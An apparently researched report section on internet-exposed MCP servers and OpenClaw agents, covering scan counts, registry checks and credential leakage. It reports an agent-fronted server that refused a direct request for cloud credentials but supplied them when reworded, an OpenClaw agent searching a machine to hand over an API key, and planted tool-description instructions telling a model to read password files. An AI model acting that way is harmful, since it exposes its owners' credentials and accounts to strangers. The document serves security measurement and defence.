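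The 40.55% share is the most useful because its base includes servers that require a login. The researchers kept only servers whose replies they could recognise as MCP, so they may have missed some that answered requests that lacked a login with an ordinary error message. That would make the true share of open servers lower. However, 32 of the 1,118 OAuth servers they examined more closely needed no login. If the same proportion held for all 2,428 OAuth servers, the open share would rise by less than one percentage point.

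Duplicates are a bigger uncertainty. More than a third of those 1,118 servers were duplicates, such as one server reachable at several addresses. The study doesn't report how many of the 3,233 open servers were duplicates, and a different rate among them would change the overall share.

Aleinikov (2026) reported a newer, higher figure on 2 December in *MCP Server Security Best Practices (2026)*. In data from the directory AllMCPs, 53% of 8,774 remote servers had no login. People list a server in a directory because they want others to find it, so this group may contain more servers that are open on purpose. The figure therefore isn't evidence that the share on the wider internet rose from 41% to 53% in half a year.

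### The figure of 687

Padilla also reports 687 tools for running commands, all of them open to strangers, on the 640 servers that the four scans confirmed. Censys had already published the same number, but as a count of services that offered some form of control over the systems they ran on. Padilla cites Censys only for the total of 21,000 servers and presents the 687 as a result of the new study.

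The count of 687 command tools fits poorly with the rest of Padilla's data. The paper describes its critical-rated servers as those that let strangers run commands, and the three scans that recorded them found 17, 41 and 35. Even if these were 93 different servers, they would have to average more than seven command tools each to reach 687. The services in the Censys scan averaged 6.5 tools, data sources and prompt templates combined. Padilla doesn't break the 687 down by server.

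This could be a coincidence, or the number may have come from Censys and been repeated with a different unit. We can't tell which from the paper alone. Until Padilla publishes a breakdown, it is safer to use the figure only as Censys reported it.

Censys sorted services by the names of their tools, and its system-control category includes tools for managing running programs as well as tools for issuing commands. Only about 90 services had tools whose names plainly referred to running commands, and Censys didn't test whether those tools worked.

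### Why the totals differ

Censys and Zhou et al. published within weeks of each other, but Censys counted almost four times as many open servers. Part of the gap arises because Censys counted services, while Zhou et al. identified servers by network address. The 12,520 services Censys counted shared 8,758 addresses, one of which had 177 services. Identifying servers by address probably also caused Zhou et al. to miss many of the 4,823 services that answered only requests using the right website name.

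Bitsight knew of hundreds of millions of web addresses, which Cruz considered too many to test in a reasonable time. The company tested only those that showed typical signs of MCP, and checked only the most common locations on each. It would have missed servers in unusual locations, so its total of about 1,000 is a minimum.

The Censys count rose about 68% in eight days, from 12,520 to more than 21,000, but much of the increase probably came from finding servers that already existed. Censys had begun looking for MCP servers only on 24 April, so its first total came from four days of scanning. It warned that the numbers would change quickly, both because its scanners would find more servers and because more people were using MCP.

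TrendAI's two counts, made months apart, are a better guide to growth because they come from the same company. The count nearly tripled, from 492 to 1,467. The comparison depends on TrendAI having searched the same way both times and removed decoys, which Oliveira and Fiser don't confirm.

Security researchers set up fake servers to watch who attacks them, and these decoys can badly distort a count. Cruz found more than 1,100 apparent MCP decoys, which outnumbered the real open servers. They all returned the same session identifier and failed to provide valid data when Bitsight probed further. They imitated an outdated way of connecting to MCP servers, which 1,227 of the 1,467 servers in TrendAI's later count also used. TrendAI may therefore have counted some decoys, but this overlap doesn't prove it, because many genuine servers also connected that way.

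Censys concluded that one of the most alarming servers in its scan was probably a decoy or a deliberate test, because none of the numerous access keys it advertised appeared to be genuine. The server had looked like a company's live system.

Many open servers also stop answering within days. Of the 464 servers that answered Padilla on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) didn't answer three days later. Padilla suggests many were temporary test deployments or ran on laptops that went offline. Some may have been unreachable only during the second scan, so fewer than 193 may have gone for good. Padilla's total of 640 combines four scans, the largest of which found 464 servers, so it overstates how many were online at any one time.

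The servers that Padilla rated critical were less likely to disappear, with only 9 of 41 (22%) missing from the next scan. The sample is small, but if it is typical, the most dangerous servers also tend to stay online longest.

Other servers are open on purpose. Cruz found some that gave AI applications access to public documentation, where a login would do little. A count of servers without a login includes both these and servers that someone forgot to protect.

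The scans disagree about which version of MCP the servers use. Wiz reports that nearly all the servers it found used the original version, which had no login rules, and gives this as one reason for the missing logins. In the Censys scan, 89.4% used the March 2025 version, which introduced those rules. The scanners may have caused this difference, because a server that supports several versions may accept whichever one the scanner proposes. If the Censys figure is right, most of the open servers already supported a version with login rules, so updating the protocol alone wouldn't have closed them.

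Headline counts of exposed AI software cover a much broader group than MCP servers. Censys counted 267,915 servers exposing AI-related software in July 2026, of which 113,926 ran the automation program n8n (Hinton, 2026, *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw*). Researchers at Mysterium VPN counted 36,769 exposed AI endpoints (Paganini, 2026, *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*). The Censys total is more than seven times the Mysterium VPN total.

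### How a server lends out its credentials

If a stranger asks the second company's copy of the order tool for customer records, the tool fetches them with its stored credential. The database's login works correctly, but it checks the tool and not the person using it. Wiz calls such servers privileged proxies, and TrendAI notes that every client of such a server inherits the same access.

A stranger can use the database through the tool without seeing the password. Changing the password wouldn't help, because the owner would give the tool the new one and the tool would still use it for anyone who called. The owner has to add a login to the tool or restrict what its database account can do. Restricting the account is useful even with a login, because it limits the damage if the login fails.

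If a server uses a paid service, Cruz points out, strangers can also use that service through it, and the owner gets the bill. If they send enough requests, the provider could block the owner's account.

Some servers return credentials in their responses. Wiz found one tool that returned a database address containing the password, and another that returned logs containing access keys. One server put an AI agent between the caller and the company's systems, with the model's judgement as the only check on the caller. The agent refused a direct request for cloud credentials but supplied them when the researchers reworded the request.

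Database access was the most common sensitive function in the Censys scan, appearing on 1,056 services. TrendAI's first scan found 1,402 tools on 492 servers, and its second found 70 machines with a tool for running database queries. Oliveira and Fiser also found at least three servers with a feature for reading patients' medical records.

Wiz gives a better idea of what these tools could reach because its researchers called some of them, avoiding any that could change or delete anything. One server returned a named person's retirement-account balance without requiring a login. Another gave access to an internal issue tracker that contained security cases and passwords. Some of the open servers belonged to Fortune 500 companies.

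About 10% of the exposed servers in Wiz's research gave access to a sensitive system, or about one in seven of those that listed their tools to anonymous callers. If one in seven of the 11,379 services with tools in the Censys scan also gave such access, that would be about 1,600 services. The real number is probably lower, because Wiz studied organisations' cloud systems, whereas the Censys count probably includes many hobby projects. Wiz also doesn't say how many servers its percentages are based on.

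The clearest confirmed case comes from Zhou and colleagues, who picked open servers at random to see what strangers could reach. Most were tests or demonstrations and didn't appear to hold sensitive data, but one served a company's customer relationship management system. The company had meant the server to be internal but had mistakenly left it without authentication.

Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records, including customers' names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. The researchers reported the problem to the company and obtained a vulnerability identifier for it, CVE-2025-61510.

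This case closely resembles the order tool case. The study doesn't report how many servers the researchers sampled, so the case can't be used to estimate how common such exposures are. It also doesn't report whether anyone else had read the records before the researchers found them.

### Strangers look for servers that nobody has announced

A server may be at risk even if its address appears in no directory. In *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials*, Santander Pelaez (2026) examined 14 days of logs from a small web host whose sites included a WordPress site and a devotional site. The host had never run an MCP server, but 49 different network addresses sent it correctly formed MCP greetings, more addresses than sent any other kind of probe in the logs.

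These callers couldn't have found the host in a list of MCP servers, so they were evidently trying large numbers of machines to see which would respond. They would have sent the same requests to a real MCP server at the usual location on that host, even if its owner had told no one about it.

A greeting alone isn't enough to tell why someone sent it. Censys, Bitsight and the academic researchers all sent similar messages to find servers, so some of the 49 addresses may belong to people doing the same kind of work. One organisation may also use many addresses. The same logs contained requests for files in which AI coding assistants store passwords and access tokens, which are harder to explain as research. The evidence comes from only one host, but it is more informative because the host was ordinary and nobody had a special reason to look there.

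Decoy servers help distinguish curiosity from attack. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, put several decoy MCP servers online in late 2025. Strangers found all of them within days, but nobody tried an attack specific to MCP. In another study, searches for MCP servers made up 60% of the attack traffic by the end of January 2026, according to Techzine.

A later decoy attracted tool misuse as well as searches. OffSeq's *AI-Native security platform*, an entry in a threat database, describes an MCP server with no login that unnamed researchers ran between May and July 2026. About 1,000 sources reached it, 596 of them used the protocol, and 24 went on to misuse its tools, including 19 that looked for credentials. Tool calls rose from 39 in May to 877 by mid-July.

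About 4% of the sources that used the protocol misused the server. At that rate, about two of the 49 addresses in Santander Pelaez's logs would have gone on to do harm. An open server that receives greetings every week could still lose its data to a single harmful source.

Two other reports suggest that attackers' interest continued. Callahan's *NadMesh Botnet Marks the Shift From AI Compute Theft to Credential Harvesting* describes a network of hijacked machines, discovered in early July 2026, that searches exposed AI services for cloud credentials and prioritizes MCP servers. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that Wiz's decoys recorded sustained attacks on MCP servers and other AI services over 90 days.

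### What would show actual harm

Scans are worse at revealing harm to MCP servers than they were at revealing harm to databases. Attackers who wiped MongoDB servers left ransom notes, which researchers could count from outside. Someone who copies customer records through an MCP server has no reason to leave a note, and the server looks the same to a scanner afterwards.

In security tests, Padilla found 68 flaws serious enough to report and had published 19 of them by the time of the paper. The flaws show what an attacker could have done to those servers, but not that anyone had done it.

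The server owner's logs could settle some cases if they showed who called each tool and which records each tool returned, but many servers keep few logs or none. The logs of the database behind the server are a poor substitute because, as Wiz notes, a stranger's request arrives with the server's usual credential and looks almost the same as a legitimate one. Such a request also produces no failed logins that would trigger an alarm.

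Somebody later used three credentials stolen from the decoy server that OffSeq describes against a live Amazon cloud account, and in two cases tried to run AI models there. This is much stronger evidence of criminal intent than a greeting or even a tool call. But researchers set up that server to be attacked, so the case doesn't show how often the owners of real servers lose anything.

Researchers would need the owners' help to estimate that. They could choose open servers at random, exclude decoys and servers that are public on purpose, and ask the remaining owners to check their logs, replace their credentials, and then watch for attempts to use the old ones. Many owners would be hard to reach, since Padilla found that most MCP servers belong to individual developers, some of whom have abandoned the code while their servers keep running.

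## What a registry listing does and does not establish

A listing in the official MCP registry establishes which account or website controls a server's name. It is poor evidence that the server is safe, and the publisher can later change what the name points to. People choosing a server may still find a listing reassuring, because they can't easily tell whether the developer has abandoned the server or left it open to strangers.

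### What a listing contains

An entry in the official MCP Registry gives the server's name and version, a short description, and either the location of a downloadable package or the network address of a running server. Publishers write the entries, and the Model Context Protocol project calls the contents "self-reported information". *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026), a study of how entries change over time, reports that descriptions can't exceed 100 characters.

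A registry entry omits the tool definitions that a server sends to AI applications. A server's entry might read "Query your order database" whether its tool can only read orders or can also delete them. A user would have to connect to the server or read its code to find out. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, found no tool definitions in any of the registry's 72,606 version records, because the format has no field for them.

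Some publishers state in the description how many tools their server has. Bharti found 861 entries that do this, and in one of them the stated number rose from 8 to 27 in one day. Someone who had approved the first eight tools couldn't have learned from the entry what the other 19 did.

The registry doesn't accept private servers, and the Model Context Protocol project advises companies to list those in their own registries. But this rule only requires that strangers can download the package or reach the server, so a server that somebody exposed by mistake meets it too.

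### What the registry checks

A developer must prove control of a GitHub account or a web domain before publishing a server, and the Model Context Protocol's rules make that account or domain the first part of the server's name. Only someone who controls the GitHub account "alice" can publish under a name that begins "io.github.alice". About 72% of names in the registry use a GitHub account, according to Bharti.

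The registry also checks that publishers control the packages they list. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Supported Package Types* explains that most kinds of package must contain the server's registry name, so a publisher can't simply claim someone else's package. For one kind, the publisher instead supplies a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The registry doesn't verify the hash, but client programs do before installing the package.

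One of these checks had a serious gap. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-45781*, the registry accepted a container image without checking who controlled it if the image library was refusing requests. A publisher could therefore list somebody else's image under their own name. Version 1.7.9 of the registry software fixed this.

Even when the checks work, users have to know which account to trust. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) found 408 groups of MCP packages on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code, whose names differed only by an added part such as "-mcp" or "-mcp-server". Different developers maintained the packages in about 80% of the groups, so a user looking for a company's official tool could easily pick the wrong one.

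An account name can also pass to another person. Li and Gao studied 67,057 servers on six registries, not including the official one, and found 212 listings that pointed to deleted GitHub accounts whose names anyone could register. Another 304 pointed to the old names of renamed accounts, and those names were also available. Anyone who registered one of these names could put a different server where the listing pointed. The official registry's check proves who controls an account when they publish, which may not be the person who controlled it when a user first chose the server.

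Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* advises users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". Under the policy, the maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work, but keep "Servers with security vulnerabilities". A copy of the order tool without a login could therefore stay listed even after someone reported the problem. When the maintainers remove a server, they usually just mark its entry as deleted, and each marketplace that copied the entry decides whether to drop it.

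The maintainers leave security scanning to others. *MCP Community Begins Work on Official MCP Metaregistry* (Gooding, 2025) quotes one of them, Tadas Antanavicius, as saying that they would leave source code concerns to package registries and defer any scanning of their own to later versions. This division of work is reasonable for a registry that holds no code, but it leaves gaps. A package registry that checks for malware has no reason to reject a non-malicious program that lacks a login, and a remote server may have no package to scan.

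The maintainers also expect marketplaces to add their own checks, and most applications are supposed to get their listings from marketplaces rather than directly from the registry. OX Security, which sells security products, reports that 9 of 11 marketplaces accepted its malicious test server without review and that only GitHub's blocked it. These figures don't account for one marketplace, but they suggest that few marketplaces were doing the checks the maintainers had left to them.

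### A census of the code behind the listings

Kraishan downloaded the whole official registry in August 2026, when it listed 21,643 servers, and obtained source code for 14,353 of them (66.3%). Most of the rest named no usable code repository. Another 2,548 named one that no longer existed, so a server can stay listed after its repository is gone.

A scanning program then searched up to 40 files per repository for 31 patterns that suggest a weakness. Kraishan didn't run or connect to any of the servers. The scanner flagged at least one problem in 2,183 servers (15.2%) and a high-severity problem in 1,599 (11.1%).

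Scanners of this kind often raise false alarms, because a line of code can look dangerous when the rest of the program makes it harmless. Kraishan therefore checked 414 results by hand. The scanner had flagged 294 of them as problems, 42 for each of seven kinds of weakness, and 165 of those 294 (56%) were real. The other 120 were files in which the scanner had found nothing.

The share of flagged problems that are real is called precision, and Kraishan used it to correct the totals. The most common weakness was unauthenticated network exposure, which covers code that binds to all interfaces, turns authentication off or accepts requests from any website. The correction takes three steps:

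1. The scanner flagged 1,373 of 14,353 servers, or 9.57%.
2. In the hand-checked sample, 30 of 42 such findings were real, a precision of 0.71.
3. Multiplying 9.57% by 0.71 gives about 6.8%, or roughly 980 servers.

The result is uncertain because the sample has only 42 findings, and Kraishan gives a range of 5.4% to 7.9%. The table shows how much the correction changed the figures for each weakness.

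| Weakness | Servers flagged | Real findings, out of 42 checked | Corrected share of servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthenticated network exposure | 1,373 (9.57%) | 30 | 6.83% |
| Installs other packages without fixing or verifying their versions | 425 (2.96%) | 39 | 2.75% |
| Fetches outside addresses without checking them | 191 (1.33%) | 30 | 0.95% |
| May run a caller's text as a command | 152 (1.06%) | 7 | 0.18% |
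| Has broader permissions than it needs | 127 (0.88%) | 10 | 0.21% |
| Handles passwords or keys carelessly | 99 (0.69%) | 16 | 0.26% |
| Passes a caller's token on to another service | 98 (0.68%) | 33 | 0.54% |

Kraishan writes in the conclusion that one scanned server in nine "exposes an unauthenticated surface", but one in nine is the uncorrected rate for any high-severity problem. The corrected rate is roughly 7.6%. For exposure alone, the scanner flagged about one server in ten, and the corrected figure is about one in 15.

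The 6.8% also isn't comparable to the roughly 40% of live remote servers that internet scans found without a login, because many servers in the registry run only on their users' own machines. A developer who never wrote a login may also have written none of the lines that Kraishan's scanner looked for.

The scanner may also have missed more than Kraishan suggests. In a sample of 120 unflagged files, two (1.7%) contained a real problem, a rate Kraishan describes as small. But the scanner flagged very few of the 248,817 files it read, so if the sample was typical, about 4,000 unflagged files contain a problem it missed, nearly as many as the 4,719 problems it reported. This estimate is very rough because it is based on only two files, and both had the same kind of weakness, a server that passes on a caller's token.

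Other studies show how much depends on this kind of checking. In Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All*, an AI agent flagged 17,558 possible flaws in the code of MCP servers, and a second agent removed obvious errors, leaving just over 15,000. The researchers gave a random 2,287 of these to a different AI model, which classified only 438 (19%) as flaws, and people then reviewed those. Li and Gao, by contrast, checked 41 of the servers their scanner had flagged and confirmed 37. Comparing raw totals from different scanners therefore doesn't establish which of two registries is safer.

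### Changes under a fixed name

Under the Model Context Protocol's rules, publishers can't edit a published entry. They have to submit a new version, which keeps the server's name but can have a different description, package or network address. Kraishan compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had more than one and found that 4,547 (51.1%) had changed at least one of these.

Kraishan classes 40.6% of the 8,900 servers, or about 3,600, as having changed silently, meaning that their description or destination changed while their identifiers stayed the same. Most of these changes may be no more than better wording, since 3,242 servers had a rewritten description. Kraishan found all of the silent changes in public records, but they are silent in the sense that nobody notifies people who already use the server.

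Bharti compared 120 snapshots of the registry taken between 30 April and 28 July 2026 and found that 75.2% of the entries with enough history never changed. This is compatible with Kraishan's result, because the 4,547 servers that changed in that study are about half of those with several versions but only 21% of the whole registry.

A small group of servers accounts for most of the changes, so extrapolating from the daily rate overestimates how many servers change in a month. In Bharti's data, about 1.5% of entries changed on a typical day. If each day's changes had fallen on servers at random, 1 − 0.985³⁰, or about 36%, would have changed within 30 days. Bharti measured 11.9%, because many changes came from servers that had changed before. Only 3.3% of servers changed their description within 30 days.

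Half of the servers that changed did so within a day of first appearing. Kraishan concludes that a user's review at installation typically describes a server that changed the same day, but this holds only for people who install a server as soon as it appears. Publishers seem to correct their entries soon after publishing them, so someone who installs one months later will see the corrected version. Bharti followed one group of new servers for ten weeks and found that their rate of change fell by about two thirds.

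More seriously, 370 servers moved to a different host while keeping their names. They make up 4.2% of the 8,900 servers with several versions, but the share among remote servers must be higher, since many of the 8,900 run only on users' machines and have no host to change.

A routine move and a takeover look the same in the registry. Suppose a developer switches to a cheaper hosting company, logs in, and publishes a new version with the new address and the old name and description. An attacker who has taken over the developer's GitHub account can do the same and will pass the same ownership check. The registry keeps both addresses, but it doesn't record why the server moved or whether the same person runs it. Kraishan thinks most of the 370 moves were routine and doesn't claim that any was malicious.

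Kraishan describes this as a danger to people who already use the server, because their requests would go to the new host. That is true only if their application looks up the name again. In the applications Li and Gao studied, users save a remote server's address in a settings file, so their applications would keep calling the old host. This protects them from a malicious new listing but leaves them dependent on whoever controls the old address.

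### Expired domains and home computers

OX Security looked for old addresses of this kind in its report *15,465 MCP Servers, 0 Governance*. Its research lead, Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, summarised the results in The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026). The 15,465 listed servers shared 5,095 hostnames (the readable names of machines on the internet), and about 2.3% of these, roughly 117, no longer led anywhere.

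Six addresses were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. The new owner would receive requests from every agent still set up to use the old server. Nothing in the registry would change, so a marketplace that watched only for new versions wouldn't notice. Six is a small number, but it doesn't measure how many people have agents that still call those addresses.

Another 0.45% of the hostnames, or about 23, used consumer tunnelling services, which connect an internet address to a program on a private computer. OX infers that these servers run on personal machines, probably on home networks. They are the closest real parallel to the analyst's order tool being listed while it still ran on a laptop. Some may have been short demonstrations that their developers never delisted.

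OX also warns that 15.6% of the hostnames led to machines outside the United States, including 19 in China and 18 in Russia. This matters to a company with rules about where its data may go, but a server's location reveals little about its security.

OX has a commercial interest in the problem, and some of its claims go further than its evidence. Bustan writes that the company found "no guardrails and no review", but GitHub's registry blocked the malicious server in OX's own test. The number of registries the report covers is also unclear. Bustan gives five, while *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026) names three: the official registry, GitHub's, and one for users of the coding assistant Cline.

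### Popularity and planted instructions

People who can't read a server's code often judge it by its popularity. Stacklok's curated registry, ToolHive, includes GitHub stars, the public bookmarks users give to projects they like, among its minimum requirements. In Kraishan's census, the number of stars had almost no correlation with the number of problems (0.008, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

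High-severity findings appeared in 7.5% of the most popular tenth of servers, the lowest rate of any tenth, and in 18.6% of the second-least popular tenth, the highest. About half of the scanned servers had no stars, so the two least popular tenths must both consist entirely of servers with no stars, and popularity can't account for a difference between them. This rules out the explanation Kraishan suggests, that servers in the second-least popular tenth are visible enough for people to use but not visible enough for anyone to review.

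Stars were a better guide when Kraishan compared servers of similar size, age and upkeep. In that comparison, a server with 1,000 stars had about one-fifth the odds of a high-severity finding as a server with no stars. But popular servers tend to contain more code, which gives developers more chances to make mistakes and the scanner more lines to flag.

The connection method given in the listing is a more useful clue to a server's security. Of 308 servers that listed an outdated method, 136 (44%) had a high-severity finding, compared with 12% of those using its replacement. Kraishan thinks the old method is a sign of poorly maintained code.

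Servers that had changed silently had nearly three times the odds of a high-severity finding. Kraishan suggests that both may reflect careless development. But the comparison doesn't adjust for code size, and a large project may have more findings and more changes simply because it has more code.

The census also looked for planted instructions, sentences in a tool's description that direct the AI model to do something the user didn't ask for, such as reading a file of passwords. Kraishan calls this the most discussed attack specific to MCP, but the scanner found no case in 14,353 servers. Kraishan calculates from this that the true rate is probably below 0.03%.

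That limit is too low, because the scanner recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories it searched. The same calculation with 4,238 as the base gives a limit of about 0.09%. Both figures cover only plainly worded instructions, since the scanner could have missed disguised ones. It also couldn't detect anything that the operator of a remote server had added without publishing the code.

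Li and Gao had similar results on other registries. They found 18 servers with suspicious tool descriptions, most of which were demonstrations of the attack. Five others seemed to be honest mistakes. In one, the description of a tool for listing emails included an instruction to use a second tool that removes messages from the inbox. Planted instructions therefore seem to be rare in public listings, while servers that strangers could reach without a login are common.

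### The proposed repairs

Kraishan proposes that the registry keep a copy of each server's tool definitions for every version, and that users consent again when a server moves to a different host. In the meantime, applications could remember the host and package they first used and warn if either changes. Kraishan also wants safer settings in the templates developers use to build servers. The table shows which of these measures could catch each kind of change.

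| What happens | Does the registry entry change? | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher moves the server to a new host | Yes | Renewed consent |
| A thief moves it, using the publisher's account | Yes, in the same way | Renewed consent, if the user checks with the publisher |
| Somebody buys the server's expired domain | No | Versioned tool definitions, if the buyer changes the tools |
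| The operator adds a tool at the same address | No | Versioned tool definitions, if the application compares them |
| The operator changes what a tool does but not its definition | No | None of these repairs |
| The publisher releases a new package | Yes | Fixing a known version |

Versioned tool definitions would fill the largest gap in the listings. But a remote server could still send the AI model different definitions, so the registered ones would be of limited use unless the application compared the two sets each time it connected.

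*ETDI*, a proposal from June 2025, goes further by having the tool's provider sign each definition. The application would check the signature, and any change to a definition would require a new signed version and the user's approval. If the provider kept the signing key separate from their GitHub account, someone who stole only the account couldn't sign new definitions. The signature would show who wrote a definition, but not whether the tool does what the definition describes.

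If users had to consent again whenever a server moved to a new host, those with only a few servers would rarely be interrupted. Kraishan counted 441 host moves in the registry's first eleven months, compared with 4,909 rewritten descriptions. Most users couldn't tell from the consent request whether a move was legitimate, but a company could block the server until someone had asked the publisher.

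The new question would also have to cancel any permanent permission, because one that survived a change of host would pass to the new operator. Muncaster describes an OX test in which a user gave a malicious server permanent permission to open a harmless file, and the server then obtained a sensitive file without further approval. According to OX, Anthropic replied that permanent permissions are documented to work this way.

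Packages can already be pinned to a known version. Docker (2025) ties each MCP server it builds to one exact state of the source code, so a later change to the code can't reach users unnoticed. But security fixes don't reach them automatically either. Owners of exposed tools already update slowly, and pinning gives them another reason not to update. Pinning also doesn't work for remote servers, because the operator can replace the program at any time. Bustan points out that a remote server may run code entirely different from what its public repository shows.

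Older package registries, such as npm and Python's PyPI, have faced the same problem of contents changing under a fixed name. According to Kraishan, attacks led package registries to adopt unalterable versions, signed evidence of a package's origin, and a way to mark a release as withdrawn. The MCP Registry has close equivalents of the first and last of these. Model Context Protocol's *Frequently Asked Questions* compares the registry's unalterable version records with npm's.

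Comparing the MCP Registry to a package registry is fair as far as the records go, but an unalterable version protects users less in the MCP Registry because it fixes only the entry, whereas in a package registry it fixes the code that users download. If the entry names an exact package version, users also get the package registry's protection, but they don't if it gives the address of a running server. The MCP Registry also has no general equivalent of signed evidence of origin, though the Model Context Protocol project says that its security group's scope includes proof of a server's identity, including signed statements.

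Kraishan also suggests that registries publish the results of security scans, which would help only if someone kept them current. Bharti runs a scanner that assesses servers from their registry descriptions, and found that 747 of its 18,543 verdicts (4%) applied to text that publishers had since replaced. About half of these were already out of date when the scanner made them, because it had used an old copy of the registry. Bharti recommends rechecking a server whenever its description changes (about 39 checks a day) and rechecking the whole registry periodically. Even a current verdict covers only the description, because the scanner does not examine the tools.

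Safer templates would address the most common weakness in the census. Kraishan wants new servers to listen only on localhost and require a login by default, and to refuse requests from unknown websites except during development. Experience with databases and Jupyter Notebook suggests that this would work slowly and mostly for new projects. Kraishan blames current templates for the unsafe settings but didn't trace how many flagged servers were built from one, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

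Kraishan argues that structural repairs are easiest to make while the registry is young. The registry is still in preview, and the plan from the Model Context Protocol project's registry group includes no date for general release.

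## What people and companies assume about the agents they run

Someone who installs an AI agent on their own computer may think, "It runs on my machine, so it's private." A company with agents on its own network may think that only staff can reach them. Both beliefs are forms of the internal-only assumption, and neither guarantees safety even when it is true. Relying on this assumption is also riskier with agents, because one agent often has access to many accounts. The analyst's order tool could query a single database, but a personal agent may read its owner's email, send messages in their name and run commands on their computer.

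### An agent on your own machine

The best-known case is OpenClaw, an open-source agent that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger started as a weekend project called WhatsApp Relay. It became Clawd, or Clawdbot, in November 2025. After Anthropic raised trademark concerns about the name's similarity to Claude, Steinberger renamed the agent Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw three days later. Users message it in chat apps such as WhatsApp or Slack, and it acts through whatever accounts they have connected. *Navigating Security Tradeoffs of AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that the project gained over 85,000 GitHub stars in one week.

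Steinberger announced the final name on the OpenClaw blog with the slogan "Your assistant. Your machine. Your rules." He contrasted the agent with assistants that keep people's data on someone else's servers, but OpenClaw can also send data to other companies. During set-up, users connect it to an AI model, usually one that a company such as Anthropic runs. Unless the model runs on the user's own hardware, the company running it receives much of what the agent reads. Steinberger's list of places to run the agent also included a rented server, which belongs to someone else.

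Many people chose to run their agents on rented servers. In *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, Cruz found cloud servers more often than any other set-up, although an internet scan can't detect agents on home laptops. People wanted to reach their assistant from anywhere, and online influencers recommended renting a server while warning that the agent had no guardrails. Steinberger himself wrote that "Most non-techies should not install this", and the installer also displayed a warning, which Cruz thinks most users clicked through.

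OpenClaw listens only on localhost by default, but one option during set-up binds it to all interfaces. On a rented server, this can put the agent's control panel on the internet. An owner who then opened the panel from home got an error message, because OpenClaw treated only connections from the same machine as secure. The message listed safer ways to connect, but also a setting that loosened the check. Cruz found that changing this setting was one of the two most common ways around the refusal. In Redis, antirez had hoped that explaining a refusal would steer people away from opening everything.

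The other was to put a second program in front of the agent to receive requests from the internet and pass them on. The agent then treated every request as coming from its own machine and trusted it. Tenable lists this among OpenClaw's flaws because it let outsiders bypass the login. According to *Security*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation, the agent no longer treats a request as local if it shows signs of having come through another program.

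### How many control panels were exposed

Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*, the earliest detailed count, found 21,639 exposed installations on 31 January 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week before. Cruz ran a separate scan every day from 27 January to 8 February and found more than 30,000 different installations in total.

The security company SecurityScorecard reported a larger number of exposed OpenClaw instances. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives the total as 40,214, and SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) covered the report on 9 February. Two later figures use Censys data. *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026), by the blogger CyberDesserts, reports 63,070 at the end of March, and Sabin's *Companies are building with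 AI — and exposing new security risks* (2026) reports more than 54,000 as of July.

| Date | Source | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2026 | Censys | Exposed control panels | 21,639 |
| 27 January to 8 February 2026 | Cruz | Different installations seen over 13 days | More than 30,000 |
| February 2026 | Infosecurity Magazine, citing SecurityScorecard | Exposed installations, at 28,663 addresses | 40,214 |
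| 31 March 2026 | CyberDesserts, using Censys data | Installations that responded that day | 63,070 |
| July 2026 | Sabin, citing Censys | Exposed control panels | More than 54,000 |

The rows don't form a reliable trend. Cruz's total adds up two weeks of scans, so fewer installations were online on any one day. In January, Censys searched for panels that still carried the two older names, and may have missed some of the newest. CyberDesserts wrote that exposure had fallen sharply since a peak in February. But the March figure is higher than any earlier figure in the table, so that peak must come from another count. The Censys figures fell by about 14% between March and July, which could be a real decline or a change in how Censys recognises the software.

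These figures don't show how many agents strangers could control. Most of the panels Censys found in January required a token before a visitor could see or use anything, and Sabin notes that the July findings don't establish whether attackers could exploit the installations. But a login may be weak. Cruz found that OpenClaw accepted a one-letter password. Versions released before Moltbot was renamed OpenClaw could run with no login, and the number of Moltbot installations kept rising after the change, for reasons Cruz couldn't identify. Tenable reports that the security firm SlowMist and others found many panels open to the public without a password.

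There is less evidence of harm. SecurityScorecard linked 549 of the 40,214 installations it found to earlier breaches. This doesn't show that attackers got in through OpenClaw, and because hosting companies reuse addresses, some of the breaches may have happened to a previous customer. The company also judged about 25,000 of the installations (63%) vulnerable but tied only 1,493 to known vulnerabilities, so it must have used different definitions for the two numbers.

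Some of what people shared at the time was wrong. Cruz traced a popular map, supposedly of OpenClaw installations around the world, to a map of terrorist incidents between 1970 and 2015.

### Credentials in plain text

Tenable reports that Moltbot stored access tokens, user profiles and its memories of past conversations in plain text. Any program or person that can read those files could use the tokens elsewhere. The research firm Gartner, in a report that Cruz quotes, called such storage one of OpenClaw's "insecure by default" risks.

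Cruz then tested how well the agent on his own installation guarded a credential. He asked it for its settings file, which did not contain his Anthropic key. When he asked for the key itself, the agent searched the machine, found the key and gave it to him. Moving a credential to a less obvious file therefore protects it very little if the agent can search the whole computer for anyone who asks.

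Steinberger later wrote on the OpenClaw blog that the project had moved towards references, which point to a credential without containing it, so that passwords don't end up in prompts and logs. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register, describes a new local store for secrets in version 2.0, released in August. The store doesn't encrypt the secrets on disk. Encryption would help against a thief who copies the files, but much less against someone who controls the agent, because the agent needs to use its credentials to work.

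### How the project responded

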